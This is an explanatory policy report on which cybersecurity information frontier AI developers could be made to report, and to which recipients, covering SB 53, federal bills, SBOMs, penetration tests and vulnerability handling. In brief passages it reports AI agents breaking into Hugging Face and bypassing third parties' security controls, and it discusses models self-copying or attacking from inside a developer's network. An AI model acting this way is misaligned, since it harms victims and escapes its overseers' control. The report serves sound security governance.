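# Which cybersecurity information frontier AI developers could be required to report, and to whom

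## What counts as cybersecurity information about frontier AI, and why report it?

Frontier AI developers are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Cybersecurity information about frontier AI is what these companies know about digital break-ins that are likely to target them or that their own models are likely to carry out. Most of this information stays inside the company. A few US states now require developers to report parts of it, and members of Congress have proposed going further. The dispute is over which parts developers should have to report, in how much detail, and to whom.

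Laws usually identify these companies by the computing power used to train their models. Under *California SB 53* (2025), a frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning. A "large" frontier developer also had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates. Some of the law's duties apply only to large frontier developers.

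### The basic terms

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that turn an input into an output. Training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, reportedly cost $78 million. Its weights take up terabytes, according to an estimate cited by RAND (2024), a US policy research institute, so a copy would fit on a few hard disks. Training infrastructure is whatever produces and holds the weights, such as a rented hall of processors and the cloud account that controls it. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), the best-known proposal for dividing such information among recipients, lists processors, networking hardware, software components, cloud providers and the physical locations of data centres.

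The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines a *vulnerability* in its glossary as any weakness that an attacker could exploit, in a system or in the procedures and controls around it. A server that still accepts its factory password has one, and so does an office that forgets to cancel the badges of people who leave. Security specialists call a flaw a zero-day when the product's maker does not yet know of it and so has no fix. NIST defines a *zero day attack* as one that exploits such a flaw. AI systems now find zero-days too. *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole's (2026) testimony to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives, reports that Google's Big Sleep agent had found roughly twenty in widely used open-source software by the summer of 2025. Meserole directs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are six large AI companies.

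In a penetration test, hired assessors imitate real attackers. They often use the same tools on live systems, according to NIST's *penetration testing* entry, and they usually work under agreed constraints. For example, a developer might give a team two weeks and an ordinary employee's laptop and ask it to reach the weights. The team then lists the routes that worked. A sandbox, according to NIST's *Sandbox* entry, is a restricted environment in which a program can access only what its operator has authorized. One example is a test machine with no internet connection, on which a model may attack only dummy servers.

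A developer would normally use such a machine to run a cyber-capability evaluation, which tests how well a model can find flaws, write attack code or carry out an intrusion. CyBench, a widely used set of tasks, requires the model to find and exploit vulnerabilities without human help. Meserole, citing Anthropic's own documentation, told the subcommittee that the company's Mythos was the first model to complete every task.

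### Protection, capability and record

Penetration tests and cyber-capability evaluations are easy to confuse because both consist of staged attacks. A penetration test shows how well the developer is protected, while an evaluation shows what the developer's models are able to attack. A well-protected company can still have a model that is very good at hacking. Neither kind of test records what the models have actually attacked, whether outside any test or by breaking out of one, and a model with middling evaluation scores can still break into a badly defended hospital's systems.

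One kind of cybersecurity information is how well a developer protects its model weights. RAND's study of weight security sets out five levels. At level 3 a developer can keep out criminal syndicates, while level 5 is for a company that a hostile state has made a priority target. In the undated talk *Security*, a security specialist said that the leading developers' levels were "not publicly stated anywhere" and estimated that most had just about finished level 2 and were moving towards level 3. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) relays a December 2026 Financial Times report on security reviews that put both companies at or just below level 3, which would leave them exposed to government hackers. It attributes the ratings to two unnamed people. The two accounts roughly agree, but the public has little more than an informed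 guess and an anonymous briefing from which to judge whether a foreign state could steal these models.

The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* reports that, according to five people, OpenAI staff had warned since before the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022 that outsiders could obtain sensitive technical information relatively easily. A spokesperson answered that the company invests heavily in its security program. Outsiders cannot tell which account is right. Some secrecy is defensible, since a public list of unfixed vulnerabilities would help attackers before it helped anyone else. RAND accepts that companies hold security details they cannot responsibly share.

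A frontier AI developer's cybersecurity matters to people outside the company because the safeguards against misuse depend on the developer keeping control of the model. When somebody uses ChatGPT or Claude, the model runs on machines that the developer controls, so the developer can screen the request before it reaches the model, screen the answer, log both, and close the account. A thief who copies the model's weights can run it on other machines without any of these safeguards. The model's trained tendency to refuse dangerous requests is part of the weights, but anyone who holds the weights can remove it.

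Someone who steals a model's weights is in the same technical position as someone who downloads an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, calls safeguards on open-weight models "effectively meaningless" in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

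A stolen copy is also cheap to run. RAND estimated in 2024 that a thief would need only the model's architecture, which the weights themselves may reveal, and computing power at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). RAND also counted one certain case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked irreversibly. So a developer's assurance that its public service blocks hacking requests, even if true, doesn't apply to a stolen copy.

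Capability is also hidden because outsiders often cannot use the strongest models. Developers use new models internally first, and Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, expect those models to be more capable than the public ones most of the time, and sometimes to run with fewer safeguards. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of a powerful unreleased model with its usual filters against cyber misuse switched off, a test that no outsider could have repeated.

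Meserole partly answers this by arguing that recent gains should have surprised nobody. In early 2025, a group of researchers extrapolated scores on SWE-bench Verified, a software-engineering test, and predicted 87% for early 2026. The leading models scored around 80% at the start of 2026, and Mythos later reached 93%. This suggests that outsiders can estimate the general level of the field from past scores. But repairing software is a different task from breaking into it, and the forecast covers the field as a whole, so a government could not use it to determine whether the model that one company started using last month can shut down a water utility. Meserole also grants that policymakers have been relatively unaware of the trend.

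Even the record of actual attacks can be incomplete, because victims may not notice an attack or know who is behind it. *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) recounts that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, announced on July 16, 2026 that an autonomous agent had broken in, but the public did not learn whose agent it was until OpenAI came forward days later. OpenAI has since said that it has notified "dozens of third parties" about its models' activity (quoted by the blogger thezvi in *What Also Happened*). Its criteria for notifying them included cases where a model may have bypassed somebody's security controls or impaired an online service. OpenAI's published summaries are anonymized, so outsiders know roughly how many parties were notified but not which ones.

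### The case for reporting

The simplest argument for a duty to report is that bad security harms people who have no say in it. If a developer's model weights are stolen, the developer loses an investment, but everyone else faces a new and possibly well-equipped attacker. RAND makes the related point that one security team's idiosyncratic view of the threats can have consequences far beyond its own company.

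Reports are also supposed to change what their readers do. Kolt and colleagues expect other developers to revise their safety practices when they learn of a new risk, and government specialists to propose further tests or controls when they learn of a new cyber capability. Public collections of AI failures cannot serve this purpose. Kolt and colleagues noted in 2024 that the AI Incident Database had more than 2,000 reports but covered only tangible harms from deployed systems. It left out vulnerabilities and near misses, which could have caused serious harm but did not.

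Whether developers should be required to report this information is a separate question. Meserole, whose organization does not lobby, points to existing voluntary channels between developers and the US government and among the Forum's members. He would rather strengthen those than build new ones, and he warns that more technical detail can make important signals harder to spot. Arnold and Llerena argue that a voluntary system puts candid companies at a disadvantage, because a company that volunteers details draws more scrutiny than one that keeps quiet. The Hugging Face case offers some support for both views, since OpenAI disclosed it without a clear legal obligation but also decided how much to tell.

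### The forms a duty can take

Lawmakers who do want compulsion have four instruments, and SB 53 already uses three of them.

One way to report this information is to publish it. California requires large frontier developers to post a safety framework on their websites that describes, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights against theft and tampering. Developers may redact passages to protect their cybersecurity if they describe and justify the redactions as far as they safely can and keep the full text for five years. Publication is therefore a good way to report general security practices but a poor way to report weaknesses that attackers could still exploit.

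A scheduled report goes to a named recipient at regular intervals, whether or not anything has gone wrong. SB 53 requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, by default every three months. A bill that Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand introduced in September 2026 would impose a similar duty on the Pentagon's largest AI suppliers. According to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026), the suppliers would report on staff vetting, access controls and the prevention of weight theft, and recertify the information at least every 90 days. Arnold and Llerena cite the argument that regular dates remove the temptation to rush an assessment just before a product launch.

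An event can also trigger a duty to report. SB 53 gives every frontier developer 15 days from discovery to report a critical safety incident, the law's term for a short list of grave events. Event-based reporting can cover incidents that scheduled reports would miss, but only if they are on the list.

The remaining instrument is an official request that the developer must answer. A 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require developers to give the Department of Energy code, training data, weights and architectural details on request, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Officials can use requests to get information that reporting forms leave out. Arnold and Llerena favour investigative powers because authorities often discover which details they need only after a serious event.

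### What a complete duty states

Any reporting duty leaves gaps unless it specifies what must be reported, what triggers a report, when it is due, who receives it, and what the recipient may do with it. For example, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which his successor revoked in January 2025, required "information, reports, or records" about the training of powerful models and the possession of their weights. But it did not specify what those reports had to contain, as Kolt and colleagues observe, so two developers could have complied with documents that had almost nothing in common.

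SB 53's incident-reporting duty specifies all five points. A 2026 bill from Congressman Nathaniel Moran, summarized in Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*, also does so, at least in outline.

| Element | SB 53 incident report (enacted) | Moran's bill (proposed) |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Date, reasons the event qualifies, a short plain statement, and whether internal use was involved | An initial report on the dangerous capability, breach or safety incident, then supplements |
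| Trigger | Discovery of a critical safety incident | Discovery of dangerous activity involving a model that the Commerce Department has designated |
| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Seven days |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services; for 24-hour notices, an appropriate authority such as the police | Secretary of Commerce |
| Permitted use | Officials may pass it to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies; public-records requests cannot reach it | Officials may share it with intelligence agencies and law enforcement, and must alert congressional leaders to the gravest cases within 48 hours |

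A California report can satisfy the law with a date and a few sentences, so a complete report may not be a useful one. Federal proposals are also still changing. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays news that Representative Lori Trahan is reworking another bill, the FRONTIER Act, to expand its incident reporting.

Permitted use is the easiest element to overlook, but California's SB 53 shows why it matters. The law expressly allows officials to forward incident reports to the federal government. It has no matching permission for the quarterly summaries on internal use, and it requires the Office of Emergency Services to restrict them to staff with a specific need to know. Yet those summaries concern the unreleased models that Arnold and Llerena think federal security officials most need to hear about.

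## How could the information be divided among government, developers and experts?

Under SB 53, almost every report goes to a single California office. In April 2024, Kolt and colleagues proposed instead that government receive all of the information and that other developers and outside experts receive part of it. A peer-reviewed version of the proposal later appeared in the proceedings of a conference on AI and ethics.

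Three of the ten authors, including Noam Kolt, did the work at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Two came from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organization, and the others from universities and research institutes. Google would both report and receive information under the plan, which may help explain why the plan protects trade secrets more carefully than anything else. That protection would also make other companies more willing to take part.

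In an earlier, narrower plan, *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK*, Mulani and Whittlestone wanted leading laboratories to share information with one British government office. Kolt and colleagues add other developers and independent experts as recipients, and expect less cautious companies to spend more on safety once outsiders can check their claims. They cite the EU's AI Act, whose early drafts did not cover general-purpose models, as an example of officials being caught off guard. They sketch both voluntary and legally binding versions of their plan.

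### Who would receive what

Only government would learn how developers build and deploy their models. Government, other developers and experts would all learn about the models' risks and harms and the measures against them. An appendix by Kolt and colleagues applies this division to cybersecurity. The table below restates its items, which they offer as examples rather than as a finished reporting form.

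| Subject | What the developer would report | Recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The datasets, and how the developer cleaned or anonymized them | Government only |
| Hardware | Processors, networking equipment and peripherals used in training | Government only |
| Software | A software bill of materials (SBOM) for training runs: a machine-readable list of components, with versions and suppliers | Government only |
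| Known vulnerabilities | Recorded flaws in the products used to build or run the model, and either the countermeasures or the reasons for using the products anyway | Government only |
| Locations | Cloud providers, cloud resources and data-centre sites for training runs | Government only |
| Intended uses | Whether the model is meant for cyber attack or defence, or for developing software, hardware or cryptography | Government only |
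| Security tests | Results of penetration tests, safety evaluations, vulnerability scans (automated searches for known flaws), bounty programmes (payments to outsiders who find flaws) and studies of likely threats | Government, developers, experts |
| Attacks involving a model | Cases in which a model found new vulnerabilities, wrote malware that somebody used illegally, or served to break into a network or private data | Government, developers, experts |
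| Attacks on the developer | Complete reports of break-ins and leaks involving model weights or other training infrastructure | Government, developers, experts |
| Dangerous capabilities | Cyber-capability evaluations, and evidence that a model can find and exploit flaws, spread malware, trick people, break cryptography or copy itself | Government, developers, experts |
| Security measures | Encryption, digital and physical access controls, patching, backups, staff screening and audits | Government, developers, experts |
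| User access | How users connect to the model, and how the developer issues and protects their credentials | Government, developers, experts |

### Why the recipients differ

Commercial secrecy explains most of the division between the two halves of the table. A competitor that knew which data and hardware went into a model would know part of how to copy it. Kolt and colleagues argue that government needs this information because officials cannot judge the risks of a technology they do not understand. They point out that aviation regulators may inspect new aircraft technology thoroughly and that financial regulators get privileged access to new financial products.

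Not every agency would qualify. Kolt and colleagues ask four things of a government recipient:

- **Information security:** it can keep highly sensitive information from spreading or being misused.
- **Technical competence:** it can understand the reports and draw conclusions from them.
- **Governance capacity:** it has the staff, money and legal authority to respond.
- **Independence:** it has reason to respond systematically and impartially.

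An agency can have some of these qualities and lack others. An intelligence service might keep a penetration-test report secure but have no power to make the company fix the problems it describes. A consumer regulator might have that power but no staff who can interpret the report. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that governments will need time and talent to combine these qualities. They also suggest that specialized agencies might receive reports in their own fields, with cybersecurity reports going to a cybersecurity agency.

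The independent experts would come from universities and civil society. They too must be able to keep information secure. Kolt and colleagues also want them to have deep knowledge of a relevant field, especially one in which government is short of expertise, and a "security mindset", the ability and inclination to look for ways a system could fail or be abused. The experts would advise government on what developers should report. But they would not see the information in the government-only half of the table, so they would struggle to notice if a developer had filed something there that belonged in the other half.

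Other developers qualify under a reciprocity rule: a developer receives other companies' reports only if it contributes its own. This gives companies a reason to join and stops them from collecting their competitors' lessons without sharing their own. Government takes no part in the exchange, though *AI Integrity* (2026) proposes that US agencies send companies threat intelligence in return. The rule sets no minimum contribution, so a few thin reports might be enough.

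A bigger gap is that Kolt and colleagues make information security a condition for agencies and experts to receive information but name no such condition for developers, so a company that is careless about security could qualify simply by reporting. Even careful companies may not be safe recipients. If the anonymous ratings of OpenAI's and Anthropic's security are right, government hackers could steal a competitor's penetration-test results from either company.

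The plan relies on differential disclosure, which means giving different recipients different parts of the same information, or different levels of detail. The table divides the information item by item, but a developer can also divide the contents of one document. For example, an incident report for competitors would describe how somebody misused the model but omit the model's architecture, training methods, data and computing power. Kolt and colleagues would also allow differential disclosure within government, so evidence of a dangerous capability might reach one agency and not another. They would let developers remove their names from damaging reports before competitors and experts see them, but trusted agencies would still see the names.

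At least one developer, xAI, has voluntarily adopted a loose version of this division. It wrote in its safety framework that it may redact what it publishes and may give unredacted versions to vetted outside testers or government agencies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave xAI a score of 25% for sharing information with industry and government, and criticized the framework's reliance on the word "may". Under such a policy, the developer decides which agency is appropriate and when the need to share is great enough.

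### A division that ignores attackers

Sorting information by its commercial value produces odd results when the information describes weaknesses. Suppose a developer stores copies of its model weights on a server that runs an outdated file-transfer program with a known flaw. The developer's list of known vulnerabilities would include this flaw, and that list goes only to government. But a vulnerability scan would find the same flaw, and scan results also go to competitors and outside experts. If a penetration-testing team then used the flaw to reach the weights, its report would go to all of them too. That report would be the most useful to a thief because it describes a route that has been shown to work.

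The wider audience matters because an attacker could steal the report from any recipient. If ten developers took part, each penetration-test report would be on the systems of the experts and of nine companies besides the one it describes.

Descriptions of defences raise a similar problem. A competitor can learn something from another company's access controls or staff screening, and general standards, like those SB 53 already requires large developers to publish, are fairly harmless to share. But the appendix also covers patch management and backup checks. A detailed account of these could reveal, for example, that a company takes six weeks to install fixes, so an attacker would know how long a new flaw stays useful.

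Sending hardware lists, SBOMs and data-centre sites only to government makes sense for security, because they would all help somebody plan an attack. But they seem to be restricted for their commercial value, as are items of little use to an attacker, such as whether the developer intends its model for writing software. The parallel appendix on biology shows this reasoning more clearly. Kolt and colleagues would send evaluations of general biological skill, such as experimental design, to government only, but would also send evaluations of dangerous biological abilities to developers and experts. Commercial value explains this better than danger does, since the less dangerous results go to fewer recipients and general scientific skill is something a developer can sell.

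There is a reasonable case for sending the dangerous results more widely. A company cannot guard against a danger it has never heard of, and competitors use many of the same products and may build similar models within months. If one developer finds a new flaw in a program that manages processors, the others may be exposed to it too. If the flaw is already public, the others can look it up in a catalogue, and they would learn from a competitor's scan results only that the competitor has not fixed it. Outside government, that information is useful to almost nobody except an attacker, so scan results belong with the list of known vulnerabilities.

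Kolt and colleagues admit that their categories overlap. For example, a new technique for making models behave as intended is both a capability of the model and a protection against risk. It would go only to government if classed as a capability, but to everyone in the scheme if classed as a protection. They do not propose a precise definition to settle such cases and rely on the appendices to illustrate the difference.

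The appendix has the same problem with cybersecurity information. A developer's countermeasures for a product with a known flaw would go only to government, but its patch management would go to all recipients. A sentence such as "we have disconnected this server until the supplier provides a fix" fits both categories. Two honest developers could classify it differently, and a developer that wanted to hide it from the experts could justify reporting it only to government. *From Principles to Rules* (2024), a later paper on regulating frontier AI that cites the proposal, says that reporting requirements "should likely be quite specific".

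### Whether redaction solves the problem

One option is to share the lesson with competitors but remove details that an attacker could use. Competitors would learn that a former contractor's account still worked and provided a route to the weights, but not the name of the account or the machine. This is differential disclosure within a single document, and it removes dangerous details as well as commercially sensitive ones.

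Redaction is already central to how companies share information about ordinary cyber attacks, but it is hard to remove enough detail to protect the victim while keeping the report useful to others. *A SoK for SoCs* (Vasan, Benkraouda and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 18 practitioners at five organizations who routinely write and share reports on these attacks. Seventeen named the exposure of sensitive information as a challenge, more than named any other.

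Dividing the information is difficult because the same detail can be both dangerous and useful. Vasan and colleagues give the example of an internal network address, which reveals part of the victim's infrastructure but may also show the route the attacker took. In that case, removing the address also removes the observation that the report was supposed to share. Many penetration tests at AI developers would raise the same problem. A competitor would learn very little from the statement "The team reached the weights through a cloud account." To check its own systems, it would need to know which setting on which kind of account made this possible, and an attacker would want to know the same thing.

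AI tools do not remove the need for this judgment. Vasan and colleagues planted a victim's identifying details in published reports of real intrusions and asked three models to choose what to remove. Their final test used four reports containing 92 such details. When told to prioritize privacy, no model missed more than three, but GPT-5.5 also removed 50 harmless details, 35% of everything it removed. When told to prioritize usefulness, Claude Opus 4.8 missed eight and GPT-5.5 missed ten. GLM 5.2, a model with published weights, missed three under both instructions, but when told to prioritize usefulness it removed only one of ten phrases that hinted at the victim's industry, size or region.

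Four reports are a small sample, and none of the victims was a frontier AI developer. A frontier developer would probably be harder to disguise, because there are so few. Kolt and colleagues concede that readers might identify an anonymous developer from the evaluations it ran. Mentioning the size of its training cluster could also be enough to identify it.

Vasan and colleagues conclude that better redaction depends on a policy stating which details must stay in a report and which may be removed. For frontier AI, someone other than the developer would have to write that policy or at least check how the developer applied it. Drawing on the history of the tobacco, pharmaceutical and chemical industries, Ezell and Bucknall warn in *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development* that developers often control how information about risk is produced and shared, and may have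 incentives to conceal or distort it. A company that decides for itself what is commercially sensitive could apply that label to information that is merely embarrassing. Under the plan, an agency could catch this only if it received the full report and compared it with the version sent to competitors.

Redaction therefore works for only some rows of the table. A developer can usually describe its encryption standards without naming a machine, and it can warn others about a flaw in a shared product without saying where it uses that product. With penetration tests and break-ins, the details that would be redacted are often what others need to learn from. Until the developer has closed the route that the testers or intruders used, the full account is safer with a government agency that meets the four conditions, and competitors should get a short warning.

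### Sorting by who can act

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), which draws on interviews with 66 experts, proposes a different plan, based on what recipients could do with the information. Anyone who finds an AI capability that could serve both attack and defence would report it to a coordinator, preferably an office inside the US government. The coordinator would decide which reports matter and pass them to "defenders" who can reduce the danger, including government agencies, AI companies, cloud providers, universities and cyber defence teams. Defenders would get as much time as possible before the public learned of the capability.

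The paper works through a hypothetical cyber example. A company is partway through training a model when an evaluation shows that it can find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure by itself. The company tells the coordinator, which alerts the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA. CISA repeats the evaluation and escalates the matter to the National Security Council while the company tightens security around the model. Agencies and the company then use the model to find flaws across several sectors so that operators can repair them. When a hostile state builds a similar model a year later, its attacks have little effect. Although the example is a success story, it shows why each recipient is on the list.

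The coordinator in this plan needs technical expertise, impartiality and very strong security, much like the government recipient that Kolt and colleagues describe. It also needs trusted relationships with companies and defenders. It needs less power of its own because its main job is to pass reports to bodies that can act.

The two plans disagree most clearly about trade secrets. Kolt and colleagues would give government a model's architecture, data and training techniques. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* would exclude these from reports because they are commercially sensitive and a thief could use them to build a competing system. Excluding them would prevent an agency from leaking them, but officials who suspected that somebody had tampered with a model's training data would first have to ask what the data were. The paper is less strict about information that could identify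 physical targets, since its reports would still include the location and provider of the computing power.

### The recipients left out

The table leaves out the people whom a model has attacked. If a model breaks into a hospital's network, the developer reports it to government, competitors and experts, but the scheme proposed by Kolt and colleagues doesn't include the hospital. An agency might pass on a warning, but the plan doesn't require it to. The hospital has the most urgent use for the report, because it needs to change passwords and look for whatever the model left behind. It would need to know when the attack happened, which machines were affected and how the model got in. The developer could share these details without revealing how it trained the model.

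The table also omits the maintainers of flawed software. It covers cases in which a model discovers a new vulnerability, as Google's Big Sleep has done, and Kolt and colleagues propose that developers describe such cases to government, competitors and experts. None of these recipients can normally repair the program, and each could misuse the flaw or let the report reach someone who would. Security researchers usually follow coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which they tell the maintainer privately and allow time for a fix before they publish the details. A developer could do this as well as making its reports, but it should tell the maintainer first.

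*Asymmetry by Design* (2025) offers a better way to rank such recipients, although it covers access to AI hacking tools, not reports. It sorts defenders by how well they could use a tool, how well they could protect it and how much damage an attack on them would do. Its top tier includes makers of operating systems and other major software suppliers. By the same criteria, a large software company would be an obvious recipient of a report on a flaw in its own product. A volunteer who maintains a small but widely used library might score badly on security but be the only person who can fix a flaw in it, so the criteria would need an exception.

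The proposal gives the public no new information. Kolt and colleagues mention publicly available technical reports only as documents that developers would also send to government. Keeping a weakness secret until it is fixed is sensible, but secrecy also prevents outsiders from learning whether an agency ignored a warning. Independent experts could raise the alarm about some failures, if confidentiality rules let them. Publishing even a yearly count of reported break-ins and unfixed flaws would let voters and legislators see whether anyone was acting on the reports, while telling attackers very little.

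## What would a developer disclose about its own systems, their weaknesses and their defences?

Under the plan that Kolt and colleagues proposed, much of the information that only government would receive consists of lists of processors, software components, data-centre sites and recorded flaws. These lists matter mainly when something on them turns out to be faulty, and their usefulness then depends on how current they are. If criminals are exploiting a flaw in a network switch three days after it becomes public, an agency working from a list that is months old may warn the wrong company.

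### Hardware and networks

A hardware inventory would need to list the firmware version of each device as well as its maker and model, because a flaw often affects only certain versions of the firmware, the software built into a device. An agency could then search every developer's inventory on the day a flaw becomes public and warn those with affected equipment. It could also check whether most of the industry depends on one supplier, which no developer could tell from its own inventory alone.

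The items Kolt and colleagues propose do not include a network map, and without one officials cannot tell how much a faulty device matters. A developer may use the same type of switch for its office printers and for the machines holding the weights. A simple diagram of which groups of machines can reach the weights would let officials tell these cases apart. An intruder would want that diagram more than almost anything else in the inventory, so it should go only to government.

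A quarterly report is frequent enough for processors and switches, which stay in place for years. Firmware versions change with every update, and an engineer can reconnect a network in an afternoon, so an agency would do better to ask a precise question about these when a flaw appears ("Do you run version 7 of this switch's firmware?") and expect an answer within a day.

### The software behind a training run

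CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, published the current US guidance on software bills of materials, *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, in July 2026 with partners from 13 other countries. An SBOM should give each component's name, version, producer, licence and at least one identifier that a computer can look up in a vulnerability database. It should also give a hash, a short code calculated from the component's file that changes if anyone alters the file.

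An SBOM must also show which components contain which others. A training program may rely on a mathematical library that contains a small tool for unpacking compressed files. A flaw in that tool may affect the training run, even though no engineer at the company chose to install the tool. CISA wants the list to be complete enough that if a component isn't on it, a reader can conclude that a new flaw in that component does not affect the system. An agency with such lists from every developer could identify the exposed companies in minutes and leave the others alone.

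SBOMs go out of date quickly. CISA expects a new one for every version or update, and engineers may change the training software many times during a run that lasts months. A quarterly SBOM would therefore describe software that the company had partly replaced. CISA acknowledges a similar problem with cloud software, where sending a new SBOM at every change could overwhelm both sender and recipient. It notes that an automated connection could supply snapshots instead.

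An ordinary SBOM omits some of what goes into an AI model. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), a forum for the cybersecurity agencies of seven large democracies, published a list of additional elements for AI. For each model, these include its producer, the earlier models it derives from, its size and architecture, its training techniques and a hash of its weights. For each dataset, they include its origin and whether it contains personal or national-security data. Other elements cover the system's data flows, infrastructure, security controls and performance.

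The hash of the weights may be the most useful addition for security. Nobody can reconstruct a model from it, but an agency that tested a model in March could ask for a new hash in June to check whether the weights the company was running had changed. If they had, and the developer had recorded no update, somebody might have tampered with the model.

The rest of the G7 list suits a finished AI product better than a training run. Its infrastructure entries cover the software needed to deliver and run a system and the hardware that hosts it, so a developer could complete them and disclose almost nothing about the training cluster, where its newest weights are. Several entries also accept a link to public documentation, so an SBOM might look complete but contain little that is not already public. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group presents the list as voluntary and open to revision, and warns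 that an SBOM does little for security unless its users connect it to tools such as vulnerability scanners.

A full SBOM of a training run should still go only to government, since an attacker could run the same database search as the agency.

### Cloud providers and sites

When a developer rents computing power, another company controls part of its security. An agency with a list of the developer's cloud providers, rented resources and data-centre sites would know whom to call after a break-in at a provider, and whether that break-in could expose several developers at once. It would also know which country's police and courts have power over a site abroad.

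The current location of the weights is the most important detail and the one that goes out of date fastest, because a developer can rent a new cluster in a day and copy weights to another region in hours. A developer could list its sites each quarter and notify the agency before it moves its strongest model's weights to a new site. A very large data centre is hard to hide, but it is easier to hide which building holds those weights, and a spy or saboteur would want to know that.

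### Known flaws, and reasons for living with them

Comparing an SBOM with a database of recorded flaws produces a list of known vulnerabilities, but the first list is usually much too long because a match means only that the system contains a component with a flaw. The program may never run the flawed part, or an attacker may have no way to send it input. CISA's guidance therefore discusses pairing SBOMs with security advisories such as VEX, a format in which a supplier can state whether a flaw affects its product.

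In a hypothetical example, a developer's software bill of materials (SBOM) for a training run lists 1,200 components, and a search of the database returns 60 known vulnerabilities. Engineers find that 51 are unreachable, because the program never runs the flawed code (34 cases) or the network blocks the route to it (17 cases). They patch eight within nine days. The last one is in the scheduler, which assigns training jobs to processors, and the developer decides to leave it unfixed until the run ends. The developer could describe these findings in two ways.

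| Subject | Report to government | Redacted version |
|---|---|---|
| Matches | 60 among 1,200 components, each with its catalogue number | 60 |
| Unreachable | 51, with the reason and the evidence for each | 51 |
| Patched | 8, with the component, version and date of each patch | 8, all within nine days |
| Accepted | Scheduler version 4.2 on the main training cluster: anyone with an ordinary account could take full control | One serious flaw; component withheld |
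| Reason | The fixed version cannot read the run's saved progress, so upgrading now would waste 19 days of training | A fix would disrupt work in progress |
| Temporary protection | Accounts cut from 140 to 12, a physical security key for each, daily checks of the logs | Tighter access and closer monitoring |
| End date | Upgrade by November 30 | Withheld |

An official with the government version could ask whether 19 days of training is a good enough reason to leave the scheduler open, and whether the 12 remaining users all need their accounts. On December 1, she could ask whether the upgrade has happened. The date is useful because accepted flaws tend to stay unfixed without one. The stated reason also shows how the company weighs security against its schedule, which a list of flaws alone cannot show.

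Readers of the redacted version learn how fast the company patches and that it has left one serious flaw open. They cannot check either claim or use it to protect their own systems. The developer should at least mark the missing details as withheld. CISA's guidance requires authors to distinguish withheld information from unknown information, because a company that does not know which version of a component it runs has a different problem from one that knows but chooses not to disclose it.

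The 51 dismissed matches deserve more suspicion than the accepted flaw. The developer has openly defended its decision to accept that flaw, but a flaw that an engineer wrongly classes as unreachable gets no further attention. An agency could ask for the full evidence on five of the dismissed matches, chosen at random. Frontier developers also face an attacker that most companies do not, a model in training or testing. It already runs inside the network, so it may be able to reach flaws that no outsider can.

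Vulnerability lists become outdated faster than any other item here. Researchers constantly add newly found flaws to the databases, and a change to the network can suddenly expose a flaw that attackers couldn't reach before. A quarterly list is therefore useful for judging how well a company handles its flaws, but almost useless for finding out which ones are currently open.

### Penetration tests

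A penetration-test report shows which flaws an attacker can combine. An old contractor account, a badly configured storage folder and a password left in a script might each look minor on a list, but a tester who uses them together may reach the model's weights in a day.

A useful report on security testing would state who the testers were, how long they had, what access they started with and which systems were off limits. Without these details, a statement that testers did not reach the model weights means little. The report would also describe every route that worked, when the developer closed it, and whether the testers tried again afterwards. Officials could use this to confirm repairs and compare developers. If testers at three companies all got in through the same kind of cloud account, officials could warn other developers without naming the three companies.

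The details of a route into the network lose most of their value to an attacker once the developer has closed it, but findings about the company's habits stay useful for longer. If testers get in through forgotten accounts in both March and September, the company has probably fixed the accounts each time without fixing the cause. A good result also becomes outdated, because the test covered the network as it was that week, and a new data centre or a reorganized team can open a route that nobody has tested.

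The value of a test result also depends on how good the testers were. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study of how other US industries enforce security, gives an example from the payment card industry. Companies that handle card data must pass automated scans, but independent researchers found that some scanning tools missed known vulnerabilities, so companies with serious weaknesses sometimes received certificates. The strictest of the study's options for frontier AI includes penetration tests by independent government teams, which would give officials results that did not depend on testers the developer had chosen and paid.

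### Descriptions of defences

A developer could easily write a general description of its encryption, access controls, staff screening or patching, but the recipient would find it hard to use, so it matters which details the developer includes.

Encryption protects weights on a disk or in transit between machines. To run the model, however, a developer normally has to decrypt the weights in the processors' memory, where an attacker with access to the right machine could read them. Reporting only that the weights are encrypted would omit this weakness, so a better report would state where the weights exist unencrypted and who controls the keys. Encryption arrangements usually change slowly, so a yearly description with notice of major changes would probably be enough.

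For access control, the number of people who can copy the model weights is more useful to an agency than the developer's access policy. If an agency learns that 300 people can copy the weights but only 20 need to, it can ask about the other 280. The count should include automated programs and AI agents that have their own accounts. Because the count can change every week as people join, leave and move between teams, a developer should report it at least quarterly, along with the highest figure since the last report.

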